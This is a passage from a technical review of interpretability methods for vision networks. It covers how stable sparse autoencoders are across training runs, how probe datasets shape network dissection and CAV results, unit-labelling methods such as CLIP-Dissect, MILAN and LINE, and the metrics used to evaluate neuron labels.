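However, the autoencoders were less stable. The researchers trained each one four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They then matched the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For a common type of autoencoder on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5.

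As a first approximation, they read this as half the concepts surviving and half being new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees, so counting the matches is more informative. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of directions were stable across runs when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were. These figures may not carry over to vision models, but they suggest that stability depends heavily on the settings.

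Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed making each direction a weighted average of real activations. In their tests, this made autoencoders about as stable across training runs as the older techniques, with little loss in reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (2026) disputes that the weighted averages caused this stability, citing related work by the same researchers which found that the gain came from starting the runs from the same point.

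Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the small network that computes the weights. They made artificial activations from known directions so that they could check the results. In an easy case with 3,072 directions, a standard autoencoder found them almost perfectly, but its weights had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Calculating the best weights for each input, with the directions fixed, raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the autoencoder missed most of them, and better weights no longer helped.

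Throughout training, ConSDL calculates the best weights for each input and then updates the directions. It recovered the ground truth almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. Across two vision and two language models, its directions agreed between runs 17.6% better than the average of six types of autoencoder, and its weights agreed 35.9% better. The six did not include the archetypal version, so this comparison doesn't settle the dispute about it.

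In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed with each other also tended to recover the true directions (correlation 0.90). But agreement doesn't prove that the directions are correct. In the 2023 comparison, k-means was the most stable technique but had the worst reconstructions.

Disagreement can also be less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable directions carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. They also found that groups of unstable directions often span the same space in each run, even when the individual directions differ. The police-van matrix shows how this can happen, because PCA and NMF share no direction there but each method's two directions span the same plane. In such cases the plane may be a better candidate for the concept than any one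 direction in it. Vielhaben and colleagues had already allowed for this in MCD, where a concept can have several dimensions.

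## How far does an explanation depend on the images and words it is given?

Network dissection and TCAV can find a concept only if the probe images show it and somebody has labelled it. Few datasets have suitable labels, so researchers have mostly used Broden or parts of it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters by explaining the same network twice, with different probe datasets.

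### One network, two probe datasets

The network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Both datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), are subsets of Broden and have labels for objects and parts.

In a late layer, 123 units passed network dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets. The researchers judged that 60 of them received very different labels from the two. Their appendix puts the number at 69, so the line between similar and different labels may be partly a matter of judgement. These are some of the results:

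| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | boat | boat | 0.043 | 0.213 |
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |

A unit's IoU can change a lot from one dataset to another, even when its label stays the same. Unit 37 barely qualifies as a boat detector on ADE20k, but its IoU is five times as high on Pascal.

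CAVs also changed with the dataset. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers trained one linear classifier on ADE20k and another on Pascal. They tested each classifier on its own dataset with pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without. The picture with the concept got the higher score 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees. The layer has 512 units, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the CAVs were only slightly more alike than random directions.

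A third test predicted the network's answers from a weighted sum of the concept labels alone. For the class "hockey arena", the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, but plaything and road on Pascal.

### Why the explanations change

Some concepts are much more common in one dataset than in the other. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's. In network dissection, a concept that covers too few pixels can't reach the IoU cut-off, however well a unit detects it. A unit that detects a rare concept well will then be given another concept's label, or none.

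The same concept can also look different from one dataset to another. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Unit 239 may instead be polysemantic, responding to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this as a general explanation because only 7 of the 69 units score above 0.04 for both of their labels. But a low score for the second label is weak evidence against polysemanticity. If horses cover only 0.01% of the pixels in ADE20k, no unit can score above 0.02 for "horse" on that dataset. A unit that responds equally to horses and pool tables could then look like a pool-table detector on one dataset and a horse detector on the other. It would be better to test the unit on a mixture of images with plenty of both.

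CAVs can differ because many directions may separate the same pictures. Suppose dogs raise the activations of two units equally. In one dataset, furniture also raises the second unit, so a classifier works best if it relies on the first, and its CAV is close to (1, 0). In the other dataset, grass also raises the first unit, so the CAV is close to (0, 1). Each classifier detects dogs well in its own dataset, but the two CAVs have a cosine similarity of about zero.

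Part of the difference may be noise. The researchers trained on 60% of each dataset, so a concept in 1% of Pascal's images had only about 60 examples for learning the classifier's 512 weights. Comparing CAVs from two halves of the same dataset would show how much they differ by chance.

### Images unlike the probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset, and recommend choosing probe images that resemble the network's training images. Bau and colleagues had already chosen probe images this way in their 2020 revision of network dissection.

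To measure how well a probe dataset represents what the network learned, the researchers retrained only the network's final layer on that dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. It matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. Because the new layer could use all the network's features, the researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on how well any explanation built from the dataset's concept labels could reproduce the predictions. The gap between the datasets may partly reflect their size, since using 60% of each for training provides about 32 images per class in ADE20k and about 17 in Pascal.

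In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) used annotated scene photographs to label 64 units in an Inception-V3, then tested each label on up to 100 pictures from Google Images. To choose the labels, a program searched a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for the one that best separated strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. Only 32 of the units responded to at least 80% of the pictures for their label, and some of those 32 were not very selective. The "fence" unit responded to 99% of the fence pictures, but also to about 78% of the pictures for other labels.

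### How many images are enough?

Even images from the right source can give a wrong label by chance if there are too few of them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large this error can be. They noticed that labelling a unit is roughly the reverse of training a network, since it means searching for a concept that fits a unit rather than a network that fits a concept. Standard results from learning theory therefore apply to both.

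Suppose that each image either contains a concept or doesn't, and that the unit is either on or off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured IoU of every candidate concept is within this distance of its true value:

error ≤ √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

Here C is the number of candidate concepts, and n is the number of images in which the unit is on or the concept is present. For a unit that is on in 5% of Broden's images, n is at least 3,165. With 1,197 concepts and δ = 0.05, the error could be as large as 0.04, equal to network dissection's cut-off. This is a worst case for whole images, and network dissection counts pixels, so real errors may be smaller. A list of concepts ten times as long raises the limit on the error by only about 10%, while halving the limit takes four times as many images.

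The guarantee assumes that the probe images are a random sample of the images one cares about. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a unit in a chest X-ray classifier appears to represent lung opacity but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If every X-ray in the probe set that shows lung opacity came from that hospital, adding more X-rays from the same source would not reveal the mistake.

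### Are the concepts harder to recognise than the classes?

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts used to explain a network's classes are often harder to recognise than the classes themselves, although one might expect a network that recognises bedrooms by their beds to find beds easier to recognise than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from the late features of an ImageNet ResNet-18, then compared how well these classifiers performed with how well a network trained on places recognised its 365 classes.

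The measure of performance was average precision, which combines a detector's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) at different thresholds. Average precision tends to be higher for common things, so the scores are normalised to treat every concept and class as if it appeared in one image out of 365. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

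The researchers also compared ten scene classes with the five most important concepts in each one's explanation. In every explanation, at least one concept was harder to learn than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The researchers argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, since a network can hardly recognise bathrooms by features it recognises less well.

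The measure is severe. If beds appear in one image out of 365, a detector that finds 80% of them and gives a false alarm on 1% of other images will be correct in only 18% of its alarms. A score of 7.6% is therefore consistent with having a fair amount of information about a concept.

The comparison also favours the classes. Their scores come from a network trained end to end on them with a much larger set of images, while some concepts had little more than ten examples. A linear classifier on one network may also miss a feature that another network uses. Repeating the test with features from a places network made no significant difference, which partly answers this objection. But those features also came from the end of the network. A network could detect countertops in an earlier layer, use them to recognise bathrooms, and retain little information about them in later layers.

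A network can use a concept that it detects badly. Suppose that five objects appear in every bathroom and nowhere else, and that one image in 365 shows a bathroom. The network has a poor detector for each object, which responds to 60% of the images that contain the object and 10% of those that don't. Only 1.6% of each detector's responses are correct. Suppose also that the network answers "bathroom" whenever at least three of the five detectors respond. If the detectors' errors are independent, the network finds 68% of the bathrooms and gives a false alarm on 0.9% of the other images, so 18% of its "bathroom" answers are correct. By this measure, the class is about eleven times as easy to detect as any of the concepts used to recognise it.

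Low learnability is a reason to check an explanation, but not enough to reject it. The explanation is more doubtful if the concept also has no obvious connection with the class, such as a bicycle for "physics laboratory" (1.7%). Ablation is a more direct check. Silencing AlexNet's bed unit made the network worse at recognising bedrooms, so the network relied on that unit, regardless of how well a linear classifier might detect beds.

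### Labels from a vision-language model

The main response to these problems has been to replace hand-labelled images with a model that connects pictures and text. *CLIP-Dissect* uses CLIP, which consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching images and texts close together. Any images and any words will do, and labelling a unit takes three steps:

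1. CLIP computes a vector Iᵢ for each probe image and a vector Tⱼ for each candidate word. Their dot products form a matrix P, where Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ measures how well word j fits image i.
2. The network under study processes the same images. Averaging a unit's activation map gives one number per image, and these numbers form the unit's activation vector.
3. A matching function compares the activation vector with each word's column in P, and the unit gets the word that matches best.

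Cosine similarity is an obvious matching function but works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. A better function considers only the images that activate the unit most:

score = ln p(word | this unit's top images) − λ ln p(word)

The first probability is the product of the probabilities that CLIP gives the word for each top image. The second is the average of that product over all the units in the layer, so subtracting it penalises words that would suit almost any unit. For example, with two top images and λ = 1:

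| Word | Probability for each image | Product | Average over units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.02 | ln 8 = 2.08 |

"Animal" fits the images better, but it also fits many other units, so the label is "dog".

The default function is a softer version that uses the top 100 images. It assumes a probability that each image belongs with the unit's concept, from 0.998 for the strongest to 0.97 for the hundredth. If a word doesn't fit an image at all, the product shrinks to between 0.2% and 3% of its value instead of becoming zero, so a single odd image can't rule out the word.

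The researchers checked the labels on units in a network's final layer, where each unit's correct label is its class name. For a ResNet-18 trained on places, 267 of the 365 class names were also Broden concepts. With Broden's images and words, CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% of these 267 units correctly and network dissection named 43.82%, although only network dissection used Broden's human annotations.

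They then used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the candidate words, and changed the probe images:

| Probe images | Correct with cosine similarity | Correct with default function |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 46.2% |
| Broden | 5.7% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 15.9% | 95.0% |

Labelling is most accurate when the probe images come from the same source as the training images, which is what Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend for the older methods. When the probe images come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of 100 kinds of object, more than half of the labels are wrong.

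The words matter just as much. The researchers used a text model to measure how similar each label was to the true class name, where identical names score 1. On ImageNet's validation images, the average similarity was 0.42 for Broden's words, 0.53 for 20,000 common English words and 0.97 for the class names. The word list can be long because a unit needs only one label, whereas people struggle with explanations that combine more than about 32 concepts. But a hidden unit has no official name, so even a long list may not contain the right one.

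CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept that is missing from the images it is given. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet with its images CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units. Network dissection can't do this, because the IoU of an absent concept is zero. But CLIP-Dissect's labels still depend on the images. It labelled a heron unit correctly without testing the unit's response to a heron. CLIP matched the word "heron" to the pictures that activated the unit, which included dolphins and dinosaurs. The same kind of matching gave the wrong label to most of the dog and bird units.

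For 500 randomly chosen units, the researchers judged the label to be a good match 65.5% of the time. Averaging the activation map discards information about where a unit responds, which makes simple local features harder to identify and may also make the labels less stable. Yan and colleagues drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from a probe dataset and labelled the same ResNet-50 units on each. Network dissection's labels varied less than CLIP-Dissect's, and Yan and colleagues suggest this may be because network dissection uses location. CLIP-Dissect also chose more abstract words, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

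### Descriptions in free text

A single word can't describe a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to other grass. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) found such a unit in a network trained to classify places and introduced MILAN, a method that generates a short description instead of choosing a word from a list.

Training MILAN required new data, since ordinary captions describe one whole picture. For about 20,000 units from seven networks, the researchers showed people the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions marked. Three people described what the regions for each unit had in common. MILAN uses these 60,000 descriptions to train two models. One estimates how likely a person is to give a particular description of a set of regions, and the other estimates how common that description is in general. MILAN then searches for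 a description that is likely for this unit but not for units in general, using the same kind of score as CLIP-Dissect.

The researchers tested MILAN on networks whose descriptions they had left out of its training. They used BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, to compare its descriptions with people's. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four classifiers, while network dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas scored no more than 0.03. This test favours MILAN, which was trained to imitate the kind of human descriptions used for comparison. A formula full of "or" and "and not" is unlikely to resemble an ordinary sentence even if it is accurate.

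MILAN also depends on its training images. It scored 0.47 when trained and tested on different units of an AlexNet for places, but 0.30 when trained on units from ImageNet networks and tested on units from places networks. It described some unfamiliar brass instruments as noodle dishes, and for other units it described the background instead of the marked region. *CoSy* points out that MILAN's need for a special training dataset limits its use on other tasks.

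Describe-and-Dissect combines general-purpose models, so it does not need the special dataset. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) collect the images that most activate a unit and crops of the regions that activate it. An image-captioning model describes each picture, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises what the captions have in common as five candidate descriptions.

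To test the candidates, the method uses an image generator to make ten pictures of each and runs all 50 through the network. A candidate scores well if its pictures rank high among the unit's responses and resemble the original top images. Suppose most of a unit's top images show a dog on grass, so the candidates include "dog" and "lawn". Pictures of dogs indoors and of empty lawns can show which one the unit responds to, even if the probe dataset has few of either. Human raters chose the method's descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the best earlier method.

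### Proposing, testing and revising a label

Like Describe-and-Dissect, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate labels, but it also uses the results to propose better ones. It starts with the names of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new label from the names and their scores, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the label's score. This repeats for ten rounds, after which the language model proposes one more label that summarises the best three. The label with the highest score is chosen.

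For one unit, the early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than both. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. Across all the units, about 25% of the winning labels came from the language model and the rest from the initial list.

One test measures how often a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than an unrelated picture does. LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84, where chance is 0.5. But LINE chooses its labels by a very similar test, using the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

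They also used another vision-language model to score how well a unit's label fits real photographs, and checked whether the unit's activation rises and falls with that score. LINE did best overall and worked equally well with either generator, but Describe-and-Dissect did better on both networks trained on places. Describe-and-Dissect also scored higher than CLIP-Dissect on all four convolutional networks in this test but lower on all four in the test with generated pictures, so the ranking of the methods depends partly on the test used.

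In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) question whether every unit should have a label. They keep only units with clear preferences, judged by how far their strongest responses exceed their typical one. They sort the 20 image regions that activate each unit most into clusters, so that a polysemantic unit can have several labels, and use CLIP to choose two candidates per cluster from a fixed list. They then generate pictures of each candidate and count how many push the unit into the top 1% of its usual activations. For one unit, 98% of the pictures of "curly dense coat" did so, compared with 26% for a second candidate about small round beards, so they rejected the second.

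In a ResNet-50, the average share was 86.3% for the method's labels and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect's. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the method's last step discards the labels that do worst by this measure. Without that step, its average was 72.9%. In the final layer, where the right answers are known, the method barely improved on CLIP-Dissect. With the same images and words, its labels had a similarity of 0.455 to the class names, compared with 0.446 for CLIP-Dissect's.

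### Separating a concept from its surroundings

Top images often share more than one thing. If a unit responds to cartons and many of its top images show a cat in a carton, CLIP may choose "cat". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this by pairing each top image with a similar one that activates the unit less than average, such as a cat without a carton. They then subtract what the two images share:

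v = x⁺ − γ (x⁺ · x⁻) x⁻

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are CLIP's vectors for the top image and its partner, both of length one, and γ sets how much to subtract. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". The top image, a cat in a carton, is (0.6, 0.8), and its partner, a cat alone, is (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" matches the top image better than "carton" does. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), which leaves only "carton". The method averages these results over all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly, and chooses the label closest to the average.

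Nearly all the top images for one unit showed spiders, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". This method labelled it "spider web", and generated pictures of webs activated the unit much more strongly than pictures of spiders did.

The subtraction can also remove too much. One unit's elephant pictures were paired with pictures of other animals in similar places, so the method removed much of what made the elephant pictures look like animals and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

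Bouanani and colleagues also used the pairs to find better candidates. They showed both sets of images to a vision-language model and asked what the first set contained that the second lacked. In a ResNet-50, adding these candidates to the word list helped more than the subtraction did. With the original list, pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels activated units to an average of 31.1% of their maximum, compared with 34.4% for the subtraction method. With the extra candidates, the averages rose to 38.9% and 41.2%, respectively.

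### The dependence that remains

All these methods still choose their labels or starting points from a unit's response to some set of images. Generated pictures can be used to detect a wrong label, but not to find a concept that was never a candidate. LINE failed to find a good label for a unit that responds to graduation clothes because none of the ImageNet class names it started from were related. For a polysemantic unit, LINE may keep improving one label without exploring the unit's other concepts.

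The models that write and test the labels also have limits. Ji and colleagues tried their method on a network trained on satellite photographs, which look very different from the pictures that an image generator usually makes. Of the generated pictures, 75.5% strongly activated the unit, compared with 84.4% for a network trained on places. When a generated picture fails to activate the unit strongly, the label may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn what the label describes badly.

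Bouanani and colleagues could not run this test on a skin-cancer model because no suitable image generator was available. The vision-language models they had used for ordinary photographs gave vague, non-medical labels, so they switched to GPT-5.2 for candidate labels. The images were also hard to tell apart by their CLIP-style vectors. The top images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96, and subtracting everything a pair shares leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original. With only the eight diagnoses as candidate labels, full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect. Halving the subtraction and adding GPT-5.2's candidates gave the best result in the experiment.

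Using a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the subtraction method, the same kind of model both finds the similar images and scores the labels. If it can't distinguish two patterns that matter for diagnosis, it may pair images that differ in those patterns and then miss the difference again when it scores the labels.

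## How can one tell whether a unit's label is correct?

Labelling methods can rank differently on different tests, as they did in the LINE paper. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which tests can be trusted.

Nearly all the tests in the literature have the same form. For each probe image, they record the unit's activation and whether the image contains the concept named in the label. A score then measures how well the two match across the images. Many scores first reduce the activations to "on" and "off", usually by counting the top few per cent as on.

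Tests of a unit's label differ in the score they use, the images they show the network, and who or what decides whether a concept is present. Some compare the unit's activation with the concept at every pixel rather than once per image. Network dissection does this, using intersection over union (IoU) as the score and hand-drawn annotations to mark where each concept appears. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on different images from those used to choose it.

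### A unit for pets

Suppose that six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds only to pets, so it is on for the first three. The paper uses this example to compare three scores:

| Label | Share of active images that contain the concept | Share of images with the concept that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
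| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

Suppose a unit activates on every image of a pet and on no others. The share of active images that contain the concept is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't rule out a label that is too broad. The share of images with the concept that activate the unit can't rule out a label that is too narrow, because it is perfect for "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet". Of the three measures, only intersection over union (IoU) ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

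Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they call the share of active images that contain the concept "recall" and the share of images containing the concept that are active "precision". Many readers would expect the opposite names, which follow from treating the unit as a detector of the concept. Zhou and colleagues took that view in 2014, and so did Yan and colleagues, the same three researchers as Oikarinen and colleagues, in a later paper. Below, "recall" means the share of active images that contain the concept.

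### Missing and extra labels

To test a score on real units, the researchers artificially created labels that were slightly too narrow or too broad. In the missing-labels test, they took the correct concept for a unit and removed its label from a random half of the images that contain it. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random images until twice as many had it. Either change makes the concept a worse match for the unit, so a useful score should fall.

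For an ideal unit, which is on exactly when the concept is present, every score in this table starts at 1:

| Score | After erasing half the labels | After doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, concept in 10% of images | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, concept in 0.1% of images | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit and the label agree. If the concept is rare, they agree on nearly every image because the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, so even a bad label has an accuracy close to 1. Rarity is the main reason scores fail. When the concept appears in more than a tenth of the images, every score except recall passes the extra-labels test on ideal units.

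A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests, for ideal units and for real ones from vision and language models. Of the 18 scores, five passed:

- correlation, which measures how closely the activations rise and fall with the concept
- cosine similarity, which is the same except that it doesn't subtract the averages first
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs
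- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- IoU, which always ranks labels in the same order as F1

Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, is sensitive to adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations. This shift doesn't change what the unit responds to, but in one network it made cosine similarity almost useless for finding the right label. It didn't affect correlation.

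The kind of score that CLIP-Dissect uses passed with some settings but failed when λ, the penalty on words that would suit almost any unit, was too small. Network dissection's IoU passed both tests, although its fixed threshold limits the score that a very common or very rare concept can reach.

Errors in real labels are not random, so the researchers also ran the test with real broader and narrower categories, such as a class and the smallest category that contains it. The same five scores passed.

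### Units whose function is known

A unit in a network's final layer has a known function because it is trained to detect one class. The researchers used such units, along with others trained to detect a given concept, to check whether each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair of unit and label ranks above every incorrect pair, and guessing gives a result near 0. The averages below cover ten combinations of network, dataset and source of labels. The other two columns show results for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

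| Score | Average | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Recall works as well as any other measure when the only candidate labels are the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because none of them is a broader version of another. Once broader categories are added, recall fails almost completely. CLIP-Dissect's 95% accuracy on ImageNet came from a test with only the class names as candidates, so that test could not show whether the method tends to choose labels that are too broad.

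Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations, while IoU needs a cut-off, and no single cut-off suits every unit. But hidden units may behave differently from output units, since training doesn't assign hidden units a concept.

### What the top images leave out

Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits, as Bau and colleagues did in 2017. This check measures only recall, which is the share of those images that the label covers, so people would accept "animal" for a unit that detects pets as readily as "pet".

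In the 2017 results, raters accepted more of the human descriptions than of network dissection's labels, but the test may exaggerate this advantage. People wrote the descriptions after looking at top images, and the raters judged them by top images too. Network dissection chose its labels by IoU, which also counts the places where the concept appears and the unit stays off, and the raters never saw those places.

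Top images also account for little of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated each unit in a ResNet-50 and measured how much the accuracy and the loss (the error in the predicted probabilities) changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the unit most:

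| Images included | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 77% |

The top 15 images each matter about nine times as much as an average image, but there are too few of them to make up much of the total. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so methods that looked only at the top images missed the animals.

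Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, which they fit to all its activations:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(snowmobile) + w₂ × P(dog) + …

Each P is the probability that the image shows the concept. These probabilities come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

### Asking people about all the images

People rarely check labels against all the images because it costs too much. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at about $600 for one label, with three people checking each of the 50,000 images. A small random sample would cost less, but it may contain no examples of a rare concept.

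They chose images that should affect the correlation most, such as those that activate the unit strongly and, according to SigLIP, show the concept. To correct for this selection, they gave each image less weight the more likely it was to be chosen. Without such a correction, correlation failed the extra-labels test in the study of 18 scores when half the images came from the unit's strongest responses.

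Mistakes by raters are another problem. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so if one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, one rater would wrongly mark about 130 of the others. Suppose that a concept appears in 1% of images and that two raters both report it in a particular image. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is really there is only

0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

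The researchers calculated this probability for each image and used it instead of a simple vote. In their main version, SigLIP's estimate for the image replaced the fixed 1%. With 90 images and two raters per image, checking a label cost $0.72.

They used this procedure to compare five labelling methods on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. The average correlations were low, between 0.07 and 0.24. Even at 0.24, a label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation, though mistakes by the raters probably lowered the correlations.

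Linear explanations came first on both networks, even when limited to one concept per unit. The researchers had used SigLIP to help choose these labels, which could have favoured them, but they also came first with the fixed 1%. CLIP-Dissect was second overall, ahead of Describe-and-Dissect. People had preferred Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions to those of earlier methods when judging by top images alone. The researchers suggest that detailed descriptions of the top images are often too specific to fit the weaker activations. They had also replaced the language model in Describe-and-Dissect with a newer one, but they don't expect this to have made it worse.

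### Testing a label on generated pictures

*CoSy* describes a test that starts from the label instead of the unit's top images. An image generator makes pictures of what the label names, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the unit more than the photographs do.

The test has two scores. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph. The mean activation difference is the average activation for generated pictures minus the average for control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose the control activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two generated pictures give 2.5 and 4. The generated picture has the higher activation in seven of the eight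 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The average is 3.25 for the generated pictures and 1.5 for the controls, and the standard deviation is 1.29, so the mean activation difference is about 1.36.

The researchers checked the test on final-layer units in four networks. Correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had average AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. The networks responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real ones of the same class, but the responses overlapped heavily.

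In hidden layers near the end of six networks, CLIP-Dissect's labels had average AUCs between 0.78 and 0.95, while MILAN's averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. Some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard to depict, so its low scores may partly reflect the image generator's limits. INVERT, which labels units with a dataset's own classes, usually had the highest AUC, but it also chooses its labels by AUC.

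Oikarinen and colleagues found that both of these scores fail the missing-labels test. Pictures of dogs would activate the pet unit as well as pictures of pets in general, so "dog" would score as high as "pet". Pictures of animals would include bears and flamingos, so "animal" would score lower. The scores therefore penalise labels that are too broad but tend to favour those that are too narrow.

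Switching to IoU would not help, because nobody has checked the control photographs for the concept and some may show dogs. IoU would count these as photographs without dogs, which would lower the score of a correct label when they activated the unit. A score for generated pictures has to allow for missing labels, so it can't detect a label that is too narrow.

The tests with generated pictures in LINE and in the work of Ji and colleagues share this bias. In Ji and colleagues' test, a label such as "curly dense coat" can pass even if the unit also responds to other kinds of coat.

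One remedy is to combine tests with opposite biases. People could estimate recall from a unit's active images, while generated pictures provide an estimate of precision. F1 then combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the pet unit, this gives 1 for "pet", 0.80 for "dog", 0.67 for "animal" and 0.50 for "cat". Another remedy is to have a vision-language model check the control photographs for the concept.

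### How far the probe images can mislead

From their limit on the error in a label's measured score, here called r, Yan and colleagues derived how far the chosen label can fall short of the best candidate. With the same probability as the original limit,

true score of the chosen label ≥ true score of the best candidate − 2r

The factor of two arises because the measured IoU may be too high by r for the chosen label and too low by r for the best one. The proof requires an independent random sample of probe images and a finite list of candidate labels, and the guarantee doesn't cover labels outside that list. In the earlier example with Broden, r was about 0.04, so the chosen label's IoU could be as much as 0.08 below the best one's. Most units in MIT CSAIL's list have a best IoU below 0.08, so the guarantee would be meaningless for them.

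For most scores, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images, but some scores start with a much larger error than others. In simulations, accuracy converged fastest, but this is little reason to prefer it, because accuracy is easy to estimate when it is close to 1, as it is for almost any rare concept. For a concept that appears in one of every 1,000 images, or about ten in a sample of 10,000, AUC and the share of concept images that activate the unit were much less reliable than IoU.

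A unit's label can change with the size of the image sample. In runs of CLIP-Dissect on between 100 and 50,000 images, one unit's labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's included "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles".

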